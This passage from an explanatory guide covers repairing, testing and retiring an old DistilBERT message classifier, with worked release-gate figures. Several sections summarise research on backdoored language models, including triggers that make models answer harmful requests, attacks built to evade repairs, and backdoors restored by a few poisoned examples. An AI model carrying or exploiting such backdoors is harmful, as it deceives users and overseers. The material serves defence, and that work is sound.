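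Filters can help with wrong labels. The company could correct spelling before classification and send every message that mentions fraud to the complaints team, whatever its label. If a report identifies a backdoor's trigger, a filter can block that trigger the same day, while the company prepares a replacement. But an attacker who can send many messages and see what happens to them may find one that the filter misses.

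### Repairing the weights

For a small model, retraining is often the simplest repair. The company could fine-tune a fresh copy of DistilBERT on labelled sentences. This would remove any backdoor that someone added when making the classifier, but not one that was already in DistilBERT.

Researchers have also tried to repair the existing weights. *DUP* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, notes that removal usually requires full retraining or additional clean models, and the user of an abandoned model may lack the means for either. Computing power is less of a problem for small models. *Patronus* reports that cleaning bert-base-uncased, DistilBERT's parent, takes only 15 gigabytes of graphics memory, but the method relies on triggers that the defender has already detected.

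#### Starting from one reported failure

Gao, Quan and colleagues (*Patcher*, 2026) tried to repair large language models using a single bad answer that a user had reported. They planted backdoors in three models with seven or eight billion weights each, so that the models refused harmful requests unless a request contained the trigger.

The method first calculates how strongly the reported answer depends on each token in the user's prompt. Tokens in a trigger tend to have a much larger influence than the rest, so the method sorts the tokens into two groups and treats the more influential group as the likely trigger. It then fine-tunes the model to reduce this total:

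total = failure to refuse harmful requests + change on harmful requests without the trigger + change on harmless requests

The first term covers requests both with and without the suspected trigger. The other two discourage unnecessary changes to the model's behaviour. This training used 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts.

They tested five kinds of backdoor on versions of each model fine-tuned for four different tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results across all 20 combinations were:

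| Repair | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 91–99% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78–99% |
| Pruning (removing some weights), then fine-tuning | 91–99% |
| Mudjacking, an earlier repair method | 10–97% |
| Patcher | 0–5% |

Repair with Patcher lowered accuracy on the model's task by 1 to 5 percentage points. Without the last two terms of the total, the repair still reduced the attack's success rate to 1–5%, but accuracy on SST-2 fell to 49%, no better than guessing. Measuring only the attack's success rate would have missed this loss of accuracy.

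Patcher also held up against five attacks designed to evade it, reducing their success rates to 1% or 2%. In one attack, the model had two separate triggers and needed two rounds of repair. The reported prompt contained both triggers, which made the repair easier. A second trigger that nobody had reported might well survive. The researchers designed these attacks themselves, so independent tests would be more convincing.

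#### Whether repairs last

*Plato's Form* (2026) tests a different repair against an attacker who knows how it works and strengthens the backdoor in advance. After the repair, the attack succeeded 8.6% of the time on one dataset and 11.1% on another, as long as the attacker did not know the exact pattern the defender used to find the backdoor. These rates are low, but an attacker may be able to try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.6% chance, the chance of at least one success would be:

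1 − (1 − 0.086)^10 ≈ 59%

A repaired model can also become vulnerable again during later training. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) exposed repaired models to new poisoned examples. In models repaired with two earlier pruning methods, as few as 50 examples restored a high attack success rate. The paper's own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses, considerably slowed the backdoor's return. The company should therefore be careful about fine-tuning a repaired model on customer messages, since an attacker could write some of them.

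*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a document retrieval model also survived both pruning and fine-tuning on clean data.

#### Repairs that leave the weights unchanged

Some methods instead change the model's internal values while it runs. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four such methods on four language models that had answered harmful requests. For each request, the benchmark checked whether the repaired model refused the original and 19 variants, and whether it still answered ten harmless prompts with similar wording or structure.

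Two methods with nearly the same repair rate had very different side effects on Gemma 4B, one of the models:

| Repair | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 99% |
| AdaSteer | 88% | 87% |
| AST | 87% | 28% |

A general test can miss this damage. With another method, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of harmless prompts resembling the attack that it answered fell by 26.3 points. After any repair, the company should test the model on ordinary messages that resemble the attack.

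In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put a short learned prefix in front of every input. This reduced toxic output by 69%, compared with 73% for a trained adapter with about 200 times as many parameters. But when they averaged a prefix trained to reduce toxic text with one trained to reduce gender bias, the rate of toxic output returned to 100%, the same as with no prefix. When they trained a single prefix on both problems in turn, the rate was 58%, compared with 43% for the toxicity prefix alone. Because a second repair can weaken the first, the company has to test the first one again after adding the second.

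When Gao and colleagues tried this method against backdoors in Llama, between 20% and 98% of attacks still succeeded. The original results concerned ordinary unsafe behaviour, so the two findings are compatible. A prefix trained on prompts without the trigger is unlikely to affect how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

### Why a repaired parent does not repair its derived models

A fine-tuned model has its own copy of the weights, so repairing the parent model doesn't change it. Its owner has to rebuild it from the repaired parent or repair it separately, and then test it.

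| Derived model | How to rebuild it |
|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Quantise the repaired parent |
| Fine-tune | Repeat the fine-tuning from the repaired parent |
| Adapter | Test it on the repaired parent and retrain it if necessary |
| Merge | Merge again, using the repaired parent |
| Distilled model | Train it again on the repaired parent's answers |

Quantising again is usually quick. Repeating the fine-tuning requires the original training data and settings, which the owner may no longer have. In that case it is tempting to add the parent's repair directly to the derived model:

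updated derived model = derived model + (repaired parent − old parent)

Using an old adapter on an updated parent amounts to the same calculation. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B after further general training of the model. Accuracy was 35.6% in sorting newsgroup posts by topic and 52.4% on MMLU. Adjusting how much weight the adapter and the parent's update received raised accuracy to 77.2% and 73.4%. A small security repair would probably change the parent less than this training did, so simply adding the old adapter might do less harm.

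Applying the parent's update at 0.6 and 0.3 of its full strength gave the better results. If the update were a security repair, reducing its strength could also weaken the protection, so the owner would have to test the rebuilt model for the original flaw as well as for accuracy.

Some adapters can't move to a new parent. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) describes adapters that keep working when a publisher trains the parent further, but not when it trains a new parent from scratch, as Meta did between Llama 2 and Llama 3. In *Heirloom* (2026), the old adapter doesn't fit the new model because the new model has fewer layers and numbers its tokens differently.

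Rebuilding also takes time. Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take 8,000 hours on a graphics processor. They report that their method makes an adapter ready for use up to 8.9 times faster. Every rebuilt model still needs its own tests, so *ReCatcher* (2025), a tool for finding errors that an update introduces in code-writing models, covers fine-tuned and merged models as well as new releases.

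### Regression tests and release gates

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Suppose the company has 1,000 past messages with labels that people have checked. The old classifier gets 910 right and a possible replacement gets 925 right. The new model looks slightly better, but the totals don't show which answers changed:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
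|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 55 | 35 |

The new model is wrong on 40 messages that the old one got right, and right on 55 that the old one got wrong:

910 − 40 + 55 = 925

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a change from right to wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that become wrong:

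negative flip rate = 40 / 910 ≈ 4.4%

If the 1,000 messages are typical and the company receives 10,000 a day, about 400 messages a day that used to reach the right team would go to the wrong one. The improvement is uncertain. McNemar's test gives z = (55 − 40) / √(55 + 40) ≈ 1.5, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eight.

Real updates can break correct answers at higher rates. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open models with seven to nine billion weights. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 tasks, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions, or at least 8%. They also looked for a measurement, such as the new model's confidence, that could predict which answers would break, but none worked best across all tasks and updates.

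One proposal is to send the riskiest inputs back to the old model. This may work well for accuracy, but it is a poor fit when the model was replaced for security reasons, because the flawed model would stay in service and an attacker might learn which inputs reach it.

#### Gates for security-relevant cases

A release gate is a set of conditions that a new version has to meet before the company uses it. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents that counts how many examples go from passing to failing and how many go from failing to passing. If the new version fails the gate, the developers discard it. The company can use a similar gate for its classifier, with stricter conditions for the messages that matter most.

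Suppose 100 of the 1,000 messages report fraud or a stolen account:

| Messages | Number | Old model right | New model right | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and stolen accounts | 100 | 92 | 94 | 5 | 7 |
| All others | 900 | 818 | 831 | 35 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 910 | 925 | 40 | 55 |

The company might set three conditions. The new model must get at least as many messages right overall as the old one. Among the messages the old model got right, the new one may get at most 45 wrong that aren't about fraud or a stolen account, and none that are. The new model meets the first two conditions but fails the third. It would have passed a check based only on the total for fraud and stolen-account messages, because it got 94 of them right and the old model got 92.

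The owner then reads the five messages. Perhaps they are all polite. One, for example, might thank the company before mentioning that a stranger has been using the account. The company could train the model on more messages like these, or send every message about a stolen account to the complaints team. It then has to run all 1,000 cases again, along with some new messages about fraud and stolen accounts, because the original five can no longer show whether the fix works more generally. Even if the model handles 100 new messages correctly, its error rate on such messages could still be as high as about 3%.

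These counts don't measure resistance to deliberate attacks, so the company still has to attack each model separately.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests that includes important tasks and previous failures. The company would run these tests whenever the model, the prompts or the main documents change, then accept the update or go back to the earlier version.

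#### The 2026 proposal for testing model updates

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes similar gates for hosted models. A "production contract" sets measurable requirements for the model's behaviour. Each type of risk has its own tests, which are run several times because the model's answers vary. A "compatibility gate" then compares the results with the contract and triggers a review if the model fails any requirement.

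For a tool that writes code, the researchers' example requires more than 95% of database functions to pass their tests, all structured output to follow the correct format, and no security violations. They acknowledge choosing their thresholds by intuition.

They tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs each. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable between models, but structured output varied more, and some models returned errors or added text the prompt had forbidden. One model's database function passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suggest the provider may have changed something, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure.

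The trial shows that separate tests can reveal problems an average would hide, but it was too small to show how often a gate would prevent harm or raise a false alarm. A gate also can't block an update the provider has already made. If a hosted model isn't pinned to a fixed version, the company can only run the tests regularly and have a fallback ready.

### Retiring a model

Removing a model's name from the main program often leaves copies that other programs can load. A complete retirement takes several steps:

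1. **Stop new use.** Remove the model from code, configuration files and the company's list of approved models.
2. **Find the copies.** Search servers, caches, container images and developers' machines for the hash of every known format.
3. **Switch over and keep a way back.** Keep one safe copy ready for a fixed period in case the replacement fails.
4. **Delete the copies.** Clear the cache of each user account. Rebuild container images, because deleting a file from a finished image can leave it in an earlier layer.
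5. **Remove access.** Cancel any access tokens and permissions that only this model needed.
6. **Archive the record.** Keep the inventory entry, hashes, model card, licence, test results and reason for the decision.
7. **Check again.** Repeat the search, and look in the logs for programs that still request the old name.

Backups need a deletion date too, since restoring one could bring the model back. If the company fine-tuned the model on customer messages, the weights may contain private data, so deleting them also protects customers. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has a separate principle on disposing of data and models. AI News, a trade publication, reports that under the later European standard, the people responsible for an organisation's data must help dispose of data and configuration details securely when the organisation retires or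 transfers a model.

### The decision on the old classifier

The classifier's inventory entry of 1 October listed three open actions, and the company deals with the first two before the December review. It downloads the safetensors copy from the hub at a fixed commit and confirms on an isolated machine that the arrays match those in its own pickle file. Then it upgrades Transformers and PyTorch in a new container. The repaired classifier gives the same label as the old one on all 1,000 test messages, so it still gets 910 right.

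The third action was to find out whether anyone maintains the model. Suppose that by 30 December nobody has promised to fix flaws in its weights. The company knows of no backdoor, but anyone can send the classifier a message, and a wrong label can delay a report of fraud. The company has also found a newer classifier from a publisher that signs its files and promises security fixes through 2028. The owner decides to replace the old model.

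The new model fails the release gate on the five messages about stolen accounts. After the company adds a rule for such messages, the whole system passes, including on 100 new examples. In separate attack tests, the system is no easier to fool than the old one. On 11 January 2027 the company switches one of its two servers to the new model, and it switches the second a week later.

Until 10 February, the company can go back to the repaired classifier within minutes. It would do so if the new model sent a fraud report to the wrong team or if the share of negative labels changed sharply without an obvious reason. It would not go back to the 2021 installation, because that would restore the pickle file and the old version of PyTorch. The company shuts that installation down as soon as the repaired classifier is running.

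After 10 February, the company deletes the classifier from both servers, the build server and two developers' laptops. It keeps one safetensors copy in encrypted offline storage, in case a customer asks why a past complaint went to the wrong team. The archived record is short:

| Field | Archived entry |
|---|---|
| Model | distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english |
| Revision and files | Full commit hashes, with the SHA-256 hash of every file in both formats |
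| In use | May 2021 to January 2027 |
| Reason for retirement | No promise of fixes for the weights; supported successor available |
| Tests | Results for all 1,000 messages, and the attack tests |
| Successor | Name, full commit hash and end of support |
| Remaining copy | Offline storage; the owner must approve access |
| Deletion | Locations, dates and the person who checked |
| Delete the remaining copy | 10 February 2029, unless a complaint is still open |

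The new classifier gets its own inventory entry, with its next review on 30 March 2027. At that review, the owner checks that the publisher still supports the model and searches again for the old classifier's hashes, in case someone has restored it from a backup.
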